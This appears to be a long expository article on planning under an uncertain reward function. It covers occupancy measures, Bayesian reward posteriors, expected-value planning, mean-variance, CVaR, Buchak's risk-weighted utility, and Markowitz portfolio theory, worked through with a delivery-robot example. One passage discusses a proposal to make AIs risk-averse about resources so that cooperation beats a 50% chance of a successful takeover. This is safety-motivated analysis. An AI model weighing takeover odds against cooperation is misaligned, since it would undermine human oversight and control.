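# Risk-averse planning when the reward function is uncertain: mean-variance, conditional value-at-risk and related criteria

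## Planning when the reward function is not known for certain

Automated planning usually starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state and action, and searches for the behaviour that accumulates the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can write this rule well. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example, since people can drive but find it hard to write down exactly how a driver's different goals trade off against each other. An agent can instead keep a probability distribution over many candidate rules and plan with the whole distribution.

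When an agent plans with several candidate reward functions, a plan can do well under most of them and very badly under one. The agent may average over the candidates and ignore how much they differ, or it may accept a lower average to protect against the bad case. Investors have long faced the same trade-off between risk and return, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) describe in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* how researchers applied investors' measures of risk to planning.

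### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a planning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which comes from the operations research of the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return of a run is its total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t.

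Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It loses 2 points by going to the depot, then earns 1 point per step sorting parcels there forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 7.

There is a second way to reach that figure, and most of the mathematics of uncertain rewards rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state:

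u(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

For the robot, u is 1 for going to the depot from the hall and 9 for sorting in the depot. Multiplying by the rewards gives 1 × (−2) + 9 × 1 = 7 again. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general rule as a dot product:

expected return = Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a)

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment, while r depends only on what someone wants. If sorting turns out to be worth 3 points a step, the return becomes 25, and we can calculate this without simulating the robot again.

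A list of numbers is an occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. For the depot, 9 = 0.9 × (1 + 9). *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that every occupancy measure corresponds to a feasible policy. Dividing the visits for each action by the state's total visits recovers that policy. If a state has 6 discounted visits with one action and 2 with another, the policy takes the first action three quarters of the time. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Planning with a known reward function therefore means maximising a linear function over that solid, which is a linear program.

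Researchers often also simplify the reward function by assuming that it is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as minutes elapsed or metres of grass. The weights express how much each feature matters. With weights of −1 per minute and −2 per metre of grass, a trip of 5 minutes over 3 metres of grass has a reward of −11. Uncertainty about the reward function is then reduced to uncertainty about a few weights. Brown and colleagues do not consider this assumption very restrictive, because a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. It becomes restrictive when the features are badly chosen. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, mention terrain that the designer encodes by its colour values, where probably no set of weights comes close to the reward function the designer intends.

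### Where the distribution comes from

A reward posterior is the probability distribution over reward functions that remains after the evidence about what people want. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2007, argued that an agent needs one because demonstrations contain too little information to single out one reward function. In their example the expert's usual action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and on to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in the first state would explain the behaviour, and so would a high reward in either of the others. They start from a prior over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule, assuming that an expert is exponentially more likely to take an action the more return it leads to:

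P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(r) · exp(k · Σ Q*(s, a, r))

The sum runs over the state-action pairs in the demonstration. Q* is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and k represents how confident the agent is in the expert.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other kinds of human feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(k · its reward). A demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories, and a person who answers a comparison chooses between two. Suppose an agent considers two reward functions equally likely. The first gives the left path one point more than the right path, and the second gives the right path one point more. With k = 1, a person picks left with probability 0.73 under the first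 function and 0.27 under the second, so observing a choice of left raises the probability of the first function from 0.50 to 0.73. With k = 3, it would rise to 0.95.

Which reward functions the posterior can rule out depends on the options being compared. In a small grid world with a rug, Jeon and colleagues show that comparing two paths that both end at the goal can eliminate the reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly treat a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted in the settings where the designer tried it out, which leaves open what the designer would have wanted in other settings.

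A Gaussian posterior over all the parameters of a large neural reward model is hard to compute because its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps the posterior in a much smaller subspace of the parameters and updates it after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a classic method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The method can then sample any number of reward models from this posterior. In continuous control tasks, it matched or beat four other Bayesian deep learning methods on calibration and on the number of comparisons needed. Nearly all these methods produce a finite sample of reward functions, each with a probability, which the planner uses to represent the posterior.

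All of this depends on an assumption about how people's behavior relates to what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that an agent cannot in general infer both a person's reward function and their decision-making flaws, and that a wrong model of those flaws almost always leads to wrong reward functions. A posterior over reward functions can therefore be narrow but wrong, and no method of handling its spread will correct the error.

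### Three routes

For example, a delivery robot might have three routes to a door. It earns 10 points for the delivery and loses 1 for each minute on the way. Part of the site has ground of a kind the designer never tested the robot on, so the tests provide no evidence about how bad it is to drive there. The robot's posterior consists of ten equally likely reward functions. Nine give each metre of the unfamiliar ground a weight of 0, and the tenth gives it a weight of −2.

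| Route | Minutes | Metres of unfamiliar ground | Return under nine reward functions | Return under the tenth | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 8 | −20 | 5.2 | 70.56 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 5.0 | 9 |

There is no discounting, and the trips are deterministic. The robot knows where each route goes and how long it takes, but not how much the unfamiliar ground matters.

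### Reward uncertainty and outcome randomness

Not knowing the reward function is easy to confuse with ordinary chance. Suppose the reward function were known, but route B had a hidden pothole that the robot hit on one trip in ten, losing 28 points. The return from a single trip would have the same distribution as in the table: 8 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. In the standard terms, used by Rigter (2022) in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, not knowing which reward function is right is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. The pothole is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance in how the world responds to actions, which remains however much the agent learns. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias: repeated flips reveal the bias, but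 the next flip is still random.

The two cases also differ over many trips. With the pothole, a thousand independent trips on route B bring a total of about 5,200, give or take a few hundred, because good and bad luck average out. With an uncertain reward function, the same function applies on every trip, so the total is −20,000 if the tenth function is the right one and 8,000 otherwise.

An agent that guards against bad luck can still be vulnerable to errors in its estimates. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this in a grid world with a shortcut past a hazard, where agents plan from a fixed dataset containing only a few observations of the hazard. An agent that applied a risk-averse criterion to a single estimated crash probability behaved unsafely for as long as those observations were scarce. Another agent applied the same criterion to a set of crash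 probabilities compatible with the data and stayed safe throughout. The experiment concerned uncertainty about what would happen, not about what people want, but an agent that applies a risk-averse criterion to a single estimated reward function likewise ignores the possibility that its estimate is wrong.

### Why the average ignores the spread

The most obvious way to use a reward posterior is to pick the policy with the highest expected return, averaging over the reward functions as well as over chance events. Since the occupancy measure does not depend on which reward function is right, the average passes straight through the dot product:

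E[Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a)] = Σ u(s, a) · E[r(s, a)]

The right-hand side is the return under a single reward function, the posterior mean, so maximising expected return over the posterior is the same as planning with that mean.

When the robot maximises mean return, its choice depends on the reward functions only through the mean weight on a metre of unfamiliar ground, which is one tenth of −2, or −0.2. With that weight, route B earns 10 − 2 − 2.8 = 5.2 and route C earns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5.0, the same means as in the table, so the robot takes B. It would also take B with no uncertainty, if all ten reward functions had a weight of −0.2. It would still take B if there were a hundred reward functions, ninety-nine with a weight of 0 and one with a weight of −20, even though B would then have a one in a hundred chance of a return of −272.

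Ramachandran and Amir proved the equivalence for finite MDPs. The values V of the states under a fixed policy satisfy V = r + γTV, where T holds the policy's transition probabilities, so V = (I − γT)⁻¹r, which is linear in r. Schwarzer and colleagues extended the proof to infinite sets of states with bounded rewards. The policy that maximises expected value also minimises expected regret, the average amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy for each reward function, because the best achievable value does not depend on what the agent does. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on this result about regret. Ramachandran and Amir state their result for every p-norm of the losses across states, which seems too strong. Linearity is enough to prove it for p = 1, where the losses are simply added, but with p = 2 an agent can sometimes do better by arranging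 for its losses in different states to occur under the same reward function.

Planning with the mean differs from planning with the most probable reward function. If the weight in the tenth reward function were −3, the mean returns of A, B and C would be 4, 3.8 and 4.5, and the robot would switch to C. An agent that used only the most probable weight, 0, would still choose B. A bad possibility therefore lowers the mean in proportion to its probability and size, but there is no extra penalty for its distance from the other outcomes.

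The equivalence also requires that the agent learn nothing more about the reward function before it acts. A robot that could phone the designer first would take B in nine cases out of ten and A in the other, for an average of 7.6. That is 2.4 points more than it could average without the call, a gain that cannot be calculated from the posterior mean alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that averaging "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Others had looked for alternatives earlier. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes work by Xu and Mannor in 2009 on the regret that uncertain rewards cause, and by Delage and Mannor in 2010 on quantiles of the return. The sensible amount of caution depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner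 that meets an unknown pattern on the floor, where a mistake would do far less harm.

If the delivery robot has to commit to one of the three routes, the main alternatives to the average come out as follows.

- The mean-variance criterion subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean, and leads to B if the penalty is very small, C if it is moderate and A if it is heavy.
- Value-at-risk looks at a single quantile of the return, which favours A at the worst 5% but B at the worst 20%, where the tenth reward function no longer counts.
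- Conditional value-at-risk averages over a chosen share of the worst cases, and favours A until that share passes one half, then C, and B only above nine tenths.
- A worst-case planner takes A, the only route that never goes below 4.
- A planner that minimises its largest regret also takes A, which falls at most 4 points short of the best route, against 8 for C and 24 for B.
- The entropic criterion gives exponentially more weight to worse returns, and moves from B through C to A as the aversion to risk grows.

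These criteria disagree about which route is right, although every one of them starts from the same posterior and the same table of returns.

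## The case for maximising expected reward, and the objections to it

A robot that maximises its mean return takes route B and accepts a one in ten chance of a return of −20. The main defence of that choice is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They derived averaging from a set of conditions on preferences between gambles, so anyone who rejects averaging has to reject at least one of the conditions.

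### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a prize may itself be another lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four axioms for a person's preferences between lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the person prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
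- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y if and only if a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, is at least as good as the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

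EU = Σ p_i · u(x_i)

The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, shows how to measure it. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and we assign the apple a utility of 1 and the citrus fruit 0. If this person considers a banana exactly as good as a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus fruit, the banana has a utility of 0.75. This number measures how much risk the person would take to get something better than a banana.

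A worst-case planner violates the continuity axiom. It would refuse any chance of death, however small, for £10, although most people will cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Most of the argument about risk concerns independence, the axiom that makes a lottery's value a probability-weighted sum of utilities. When two lotteries share the same chance of the same outcome, that outcome adds the same term to both sums, so it cancels when the lotteries are compared.

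In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to probabilities that are a person's own degrees of belief. In place of independence he used the sure-thing principle, under which states of the world where two acts have the same consequence should not affect the choice between them. A reward posterior is a set of degrees of belief, so Savage's version is the one that applies to the delivery robot. Each candidate reward function is a possible state of the world.

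### Risk aversion in money and in utility

A person who maximises expected utility can still be risk-averse about money. If their utility is the square root of their dollars, a certain $25 has a utility of 5, and a coin flip between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of 5, even though its mean is $50. This person is risk-averse about money because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Economists ordinarily use "risk aversion" to mean a concave utility function, one that flattens as wealth grows.

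Suppose a planner uses these utilities but scores each gamble by the average of its worst half. The worst half of the coin flip is $0, so the planner would give up the flip for one cent, while the person would have asked for $25. The planner has counted the person's caution twice, because the square root already accounted for all of it.

A recent proposal for AI systems uses the kind of risk aversion that the theorem allows, in which the agent still maximises expected utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that money and computing power have diminishing utility for them, ideally with the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, so the AI takes the $40. Such an AI is so cautious about resources that it would cooperate for a 51% chance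 of about $394 rather than attempt a takeover that it thought had a 50% chance of success.

The charge of double counting depends on what utility is. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. If utility is the quantity that a person's choices between gambles maximise, Bob's utility function must be concave like Alice's, and "risk aversion in utility" is close to a contradiction. If utility measures how much Bob values each sum, his utility function is a straight line and does not yet account for his caution.

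### A reversal with numbers

The independence axiom causes trouble for the risk-averse criteria even on Bob's view of utility. Take an agent that scores each option by the average of its worst half, which is conditional value-at-risk with a tail fraction of one half. It can have 4 points for certain, or an 80% chance of 6 points and otherwise nothing. The worst half of the gamble is made up of the 20% chance of 0 and another 30% at 6:

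(0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.5 = 3.6

The agent takes the sure 4. Now suppose that a fair coin comes first. On heads the agent gets 10 points whatever it chose, and on tails it gets its chosen option. The sure option becomes an even chance of 4 or 10, and its worst half is 4. The gamble becomes a 10% chance of 0, a 40% chance of 6 and a 50% chance of 10:

(0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 6) / 0.5 = 4.8

The agent now prefers the gamble, although the coin changed both options in the same way. The 10s fill the better half of the outcomes, so the gamble's good outcomes all fall into the worst half and count in full. An agent that maximises the mean takes the gamble both times, because the gamble's mean is 4.8 against 4 without the coin and 7.4 against 7 with it.

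The same thing happens when the uncertainty is about the reward function. Suppose a robot's posterior has twenty equally likely reward functions, and the robot can follow a safe plan or a bold one.

| Plan | Return under ten reward functions | Under eight others | Under the last two | Mean | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Bold | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

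If the robot averages the worst half of each plan's outcomes, it picks the bold plan. Suppose that before it sets off, the designer offers to tell it whether the right reward function is among the first ten. If it is, both plans bring 10. If not, the robot faces the original choice between a sure 4 and an 80% chance of 6, and it will take the 4. Hearing the answer therefore gives it an even chance of 10 or 4, which it scores at 4.0, compared with 4.8 for acting without the answer. Unless it can commit in advance to the bold plan, it would give up as much as 0.8 points to avoid hearing the answer.

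Refusing free information is awkward in an agent that is supposed to learn what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal among the standard objections to theories that drop the independence axiom, along with inconsistency over time. In this example, such inconsistency would mean planning to take the bold option and then abandoning it. Stefánsson considers these arguments forceful because an agent that violates independence would do better by its own standards if it satisfied the axiom.

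### Allais, Rabin and Buchak

Many people violate independence too, and some of them stand by it after reflection. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. It has two choices, each settled by drawing one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $1 million on 11 tickets, and the other pays $5 million on 10. Most people take the $5 million option. In the second choice, one option pays $1 million on all 100 tickets, and the other pays $1 million on 89, $5 million on 10 and nothing on the last. Most people take the certain $1 million.

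In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same under either option, nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. The other 11 tickets present the same decision both times. One option pays $1 million on all 11, and the other pays $5 million on 10 and nothing on one, so no utility function fits both of the common answers.

Savage gave those answers himself, then decided they were a mistake and changed them. Others reply that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just winning nothing, because it comes with disappointment. Once the description of the outcome includes the disappointment, the preferences no longer violate the axiom. But almost any pattern of choice can pass as consistent if people can redescribe outcomes freely. Applying this reply to a delivery robot would also require a reward function that depends on which routes the robot passed up, and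 few designers would want one.

Putting all caution into the shape of the utility function has a second difficulty. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Turning down the small bet requires the value of an extra dollar to fall slightly over a small range of wealth, and these falls compound over thousands of dollars until further money is worth almost nothing. Few people who turn down the small bet would turn down the large one. A planner with a utility curve fitted to people's caution over small stakes would therefore be far too cautious over large ones.

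Buchak concludes that expected utility leaves out something a rational agent may decide for itself. Besides how much it values each outcome and how likely each one is, an agent has to settle how far it will risk something worse for a chance of something better. In her risk-weighted expected utility, one lists the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the worst, and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

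REU = u(x₁) + Σ_{i≥2} r(P(x_i or better)) · [u(x_i) − u(x_{i−1})]

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A convex r, one that curves upward, gives less weight to improvements that come only in the better cases. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $0 + 0.5² × $100 = $25. A convex r can also accommodate Allais's preferences.

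For the robot's three routes, r(p) = p² gives the following scores:

- Route A: 4
- Route B: −20 + 0.81 × 28 = 2.68
- Route C: −4 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.1

The robot chooses C, which scores slightly higher than A. Averaging the worst half is also a special case of Buchak's formula, with r(p) equal to 2p − 1 for probabilities above one half and 0 below. This gives the earlier scores of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for the simple gamble and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 after the coin is added. Her theory therefore allows the reversal and the refusal of free information, though she gives a reason why an agent might accept them.

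She also claims only that risk aversion is permissible. A robot acts for other people, so if rationality allows many functions r, its designers would have to learn r from the people it serves, as they learn the reward function. Most methods for learning rewards do not estimate r.

Defenders of maximising expected reward sometimes appeal to the long run. A hundred independent bets, each with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, have an expected gain of $5,000 and, as Stefánsson notes, only about a one in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. Even a fairly cautious person should want the bundle. But this argument applies only when the bets are independent, and the robot's trips all share one reward function. It would work only for an agent that faces many separate questions about what people want, where an error about one does not imply an error about the next.

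### Risk attitudes toward value itself

Philosophers have studied how to act when unsure which moral theory or standard of value is correct. They call this kind of uncertainty normative, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about facts. An agent with a posterior over reward functions is in much the same position.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that one should treat moral and empirical uncertainty alike. In one example, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken. Since expected utility is the standard way to handle empirical uncertainty, they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is the average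 of an option's value over moral theories, weighted by the probability of each theory.

This supports risk neutrality about value only if risk neutrality is right in general. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this, and would adopt a risk-weighted version if and only if Buchak's theory turned out to be right for empirical uncertainty. Their argument does rule out a robot that is risk-averse about the reward function but risk-neutral about potholes, or the reverse, when both kinds of uncertainty give the same distribution of returns from a single trip.

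Under averaging, a very improbable theory can dominate the decision if it puts enough at stake, a problem that Baker (2024) discusses in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Suppose the robot gave a one in a million probability to a reward function with a weight of −3 million per metre of unfamiliar ground. That function alone would lower the mean weight by 3 points per metre and make the robot choose route A. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² would worsen the problem, because it gives a very rare worst case a weight of almost twice its probability.

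Some researchers do not accept that the ordinary average is neutral about risk. Dietrich (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, considers someone undecided between two risk-averse valuations. Option 1 guarantees an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a coin flip between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both. Because both valuations are risk-averse, the coin flip is worth 1 on each, below its mean of 2. There are several ways to take an expected value here, depending on what the valuations are applied to.

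| Method | What the valuations judge | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The option, with its empirical risk | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Each final outcome, with no risk left | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | The whole spread of possible values, from both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Each outcome, with the doubt about its value | 1 | 2 |

The standard method penalises the coin flip but not the doubt about value, even though this person is certain that risk aversion is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give a conditional defence of the ex-ante method, which they call impartial because the valuations determine its attitude to every kind of risk.

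Dietrich proves that all the methods agree if and only if the person is certain that the correct valuation rates a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes. The usual planning set-up meets this condition because every candidate reward function rates a gamble by its expected return, so the impartial method selects route B like all the others. If each of the ten candidates instead rated gambles by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the impartial method would give the scores above and select C, while the standard method would still select B. On this view, caution about the reward function has to come from a belief that the people concerned are averse to risk in what they value.

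Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, gives an example in which an agent is unsure whether risk aversion is rational and, by both theories she considers, finding out is worse than acting at once. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or give it up for a coin flip between 96 and 0. She thinks expected utility and Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² are equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which is. If she consults it, she will gamble if the answer is expected utility and keep the sticker otherwise. By expected utility, gambling at once is worth 48, consulting the oracle 40 and keeping the sticker 32. By Buchak's formula, keeping the sticker is worth 32, gambling 24 and consulting the oracle 22. Russell also shows that a rule that makes such normative information always worth having cannot, in general, do the same for empirical information.

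### When the reward is not a utility

The dispute between Buchak and the expected-utility theorists is about rationality, and it would continue even if the robot's reward function and posterior were perfect. In practice neither is, and much of the case for risk aversion in planning is about modelling error.

The double-counting argument assumes that the robot's rewards came from someone's choices between lotteries, but they rarely do. A designer who writes "minus 1 per minute" has not said what chance of a late delivery is acceptable. Methods that learn from comparisons, such as the one Jeon and colleagues describe, typically infer the size of a reward difference from how consistently people choose the better option, not from how much risk they would take to get it. The resulting return is therefore closer to money than to von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and the planner may well need to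 apply a concave function to it.

To check whether returns are utilities, one can ask the designer what chance of a return of 8, with −20 otherwise, would be as good as a sure 4. If returns are utilities, the answer should be 24/28, or about 86%. Route B offers 90%, so the robot should prefer it to A. If the designer requires 95%, the returns are not utilities, and B is worse than A by the designer's own standard.

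If rewards are not utilities, the returns can be transformed into utilities and then averaged as before. With Forethought's function and α = 0.1 per point of return, routes A, B and C have expected utilities of 0.33, −0.14 and 0.36, so the robot takes C. This method satisfies independence and is equivalent to the entropic criterion, expressed in different units. For an agent that accepts the axioms, the objection that rewards are not utilities is therefore a reason to correct the rewards. It does not directly support variance penalties or tail averages, which violate independence whatever the numbers represent.

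The objection also counts against plain averaging. The theorem does not fix the unit of each utility function, so the tenth reward function would represent the same preferences if every return under it were doubled. The mean returns of A, B and C would then change to 4.4, 3.2 and 4.6, and the robot would switch from B to C. Dietrich assumes that values are comparable across theories when taking averages, as do MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. Averaging over a posterior on reward functions requires the same assumption, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not provide.

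### When the posterior is wrong

The remaining reply is that posteriors tend to understate the probability of bad cases, because designers fail to imagine them or test in places where they do not arise. Small errors in these probabilities can change the robot's choice. If the tenth reward function has probability q and the other nine share the rest, the mean returns are 4 for A, 8 − 28q for B and 6 − 10q for C. A robot maximising expected return takes B at q = 0.10, C when q is between 0.111 and 0.20, and A above 0.20.

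Averaging the worst half protects against this error. The tenth function makes up a tenth of all cases but a fifth of the worst half, so for routes B and C the robot plans as if q were 0.20. But if there is reason to think that q is too low, it is more direct to raise q. A robot that maximises the mean with q = 0.12 takes C without violating any axiom.

Sometimes nobody knows the right probability. Stefánsson describes Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example of an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. A common explanation is that people consider a range of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the robot did this with q anywhere between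 0.05 and 0.15, the lowest means would be 4 for A, 3.8 for B and 4.5 for C, so it would choose C. With an upper limit of 0.25, it would choose A.

This rule violates the sure-thing principle, so the dispute about rationality applies here too. A strict follower of Savage would assign probabilities to the possible values of q and average over them. If the average were 0.10, the robot would choose route B again. The case for using a range is stronger when its limits come from data, as they did for the grid-world agent that considered every crash probability compatible with its observations.

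Giving more weight to the worst cases cannot account for a reward function that is missing from the posterior, and risk aversion can make the omission more harmful. Route A looks safe because all ten reward functions agree about the familiar ground. Suppose the route crosses a playground that the designer forgot, so its true return is −30. The robot that maximises the mean would take B and avoid the playground, while the worst-case planner would choose A because its return does not vary across the ten reward functions.

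## Penalising variance: the Markowitz approach

Markowitz (1952) argued in *Portfolio Selection* that an investor who follows the rule of maximising expected return never has a reason to diversify. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its securities, so no mixture can beat putting all the money into the one with the highest expected return. Markowitz thought diversification was obviously sensible, so he rejected the rule and proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable.

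A planner that maximises mean reward resembles the undiversified investor, because it can always find an optimal policy that never mixes actions.

### Covariance and diversification

Let X_i be the share of the money in security i, μ_i the security's expected return, and σ_ij the covariance of securities i and j. The portfolio then has mean E and variance V:

E = Σ_i X_i · μ_i

V = Σ_i Σ_j X_i · X_j · σ_ij

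The covariance σ_ij of securities i and j is the expected product of their returns' deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to do well or badly together, and σ_ii is the variance of security i. The portfolio's mean return is linear in the shares invested in each security, and its variance is quadratic in them.

Suppose a stock fund has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and a bond fund has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. With returns measured in percentage points, the variances are 400 and 100. If the two returns are uncorrelated and an investor puts a share w in stocks and the rest in bonds, the portfolio's mean return is 6 + 4w and its variance is 400w² + 100(1 − w)².

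| Share in stocks | Mean (%) | Variance | Standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 160 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 400 | 20.0 |

An investor who holds only bonds can move a fifth of the money into stocks, which are riskier, and end up with a higher mean and a lower variance. The reduction in variance depends on the covariance. With a correlation of 0.5, any money in stocks raises the variance above 100. With a correlation of −0.5, the lowest possible variance is about 43, with 29% in stocks.

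Holding many securities is therefore not enough. Markowitz pointed out that sixty railway securities are less diversified than the same number spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. If sixty securities each have a variance of 400 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, an equal split has a variance of about 125, and adding more securities cannot bring it below 120. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit the "law of the average covariance". Repeating one route does not diversify a robot's risk at all, because uncertainty about the reward function gives its trips a correlation of 1.

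### The efficient frontier

A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio has a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. In the example, every portfolio with at least 20% in stocks is efficient, but the all-bond portfolio is not. The efficient frontier is the curve obtained by plotting the means of the efficient portfolios against their variances or standard deviations.

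An investor can find one point on the efficient frontier by setting a minimum mean and minimising the variance, subject to the shares being non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a quadratic program, meaning that its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. Ogryczak and Sliwinski, in *Efficient Portfolio Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk*, describe setting a minimum mean as the commonly accepted approach, because investors can easily understand what they are asking for. An investor can instead maximise E − λV. For the two funds, this gives a stock share of w = 0.2 + 0.004/λ, so an investor with λ = 0.01 puts 60% into stocks, and one with λ of 0.005 or less puts everything into stocks.

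Markowitz also showed that the efficient portfolios form a chain of straight segments, which an algorithm can follow from end to end. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, cites a 2010 test in which his critical line algorithm traced the whole frontier for 2,000 securities in 0.78 seconds. Planning with a reward posterior can take the same quadratic form, with the occupancy measure in place of the shares. Random outcomes make the problem much harder because dynamic programming then fails, as Xia and Yu (2025) explain in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*.

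For the delivery robot, the scores are 4 for route A, 5.2 − 70.56λ for B and 5 − 9λ for C. The robot takes B if λ is below about 0.003, C from there up to about 0.11, and A above that. These thresholds depend on the units of reward. If the designer doubled every reward, the means would double and the variances would quadruple, so λ would have to be halved to leave the choices unchanged. A designer therefore needs to check the scale of the rewards before copying a value of λ from one task to another.

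### When variance is enough

By the standard of expected utility, a mean and a variance are usually too little information. Quadratic utility is the exception. With u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is

EU = 2aμ − μ² − σ²

and depends on nothing else. The curve peaks at x = a and then falls, so a has to exceed every return the agent could get. With a = 10, routes A, B and C have expected utilities of 64, 6.4 and 66, and the robot takes C. Even here, no single λ describes the agent's preferences everywhere. The rate at which it trades mean for variance is 1/(2(a − μ)), so it becomes more averse to variance as its average return rises, which is the opposite of what most people expect of a richer investor.

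Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, explain why other utility functions do not work in general. Under the independence axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a coin flip that picks one of them. But the variance of the mixture includes an extra term for the difference between the two means. At λ = 1/9, routes A and C both score exactly 4, but a coin flip between them has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 4.75, and scores 3.97. For mean and standard deviation to determine all preferences without this inconsistency, the curves that join equally good options have to be arcs of circles, which are the curves that quadratic utility produces.

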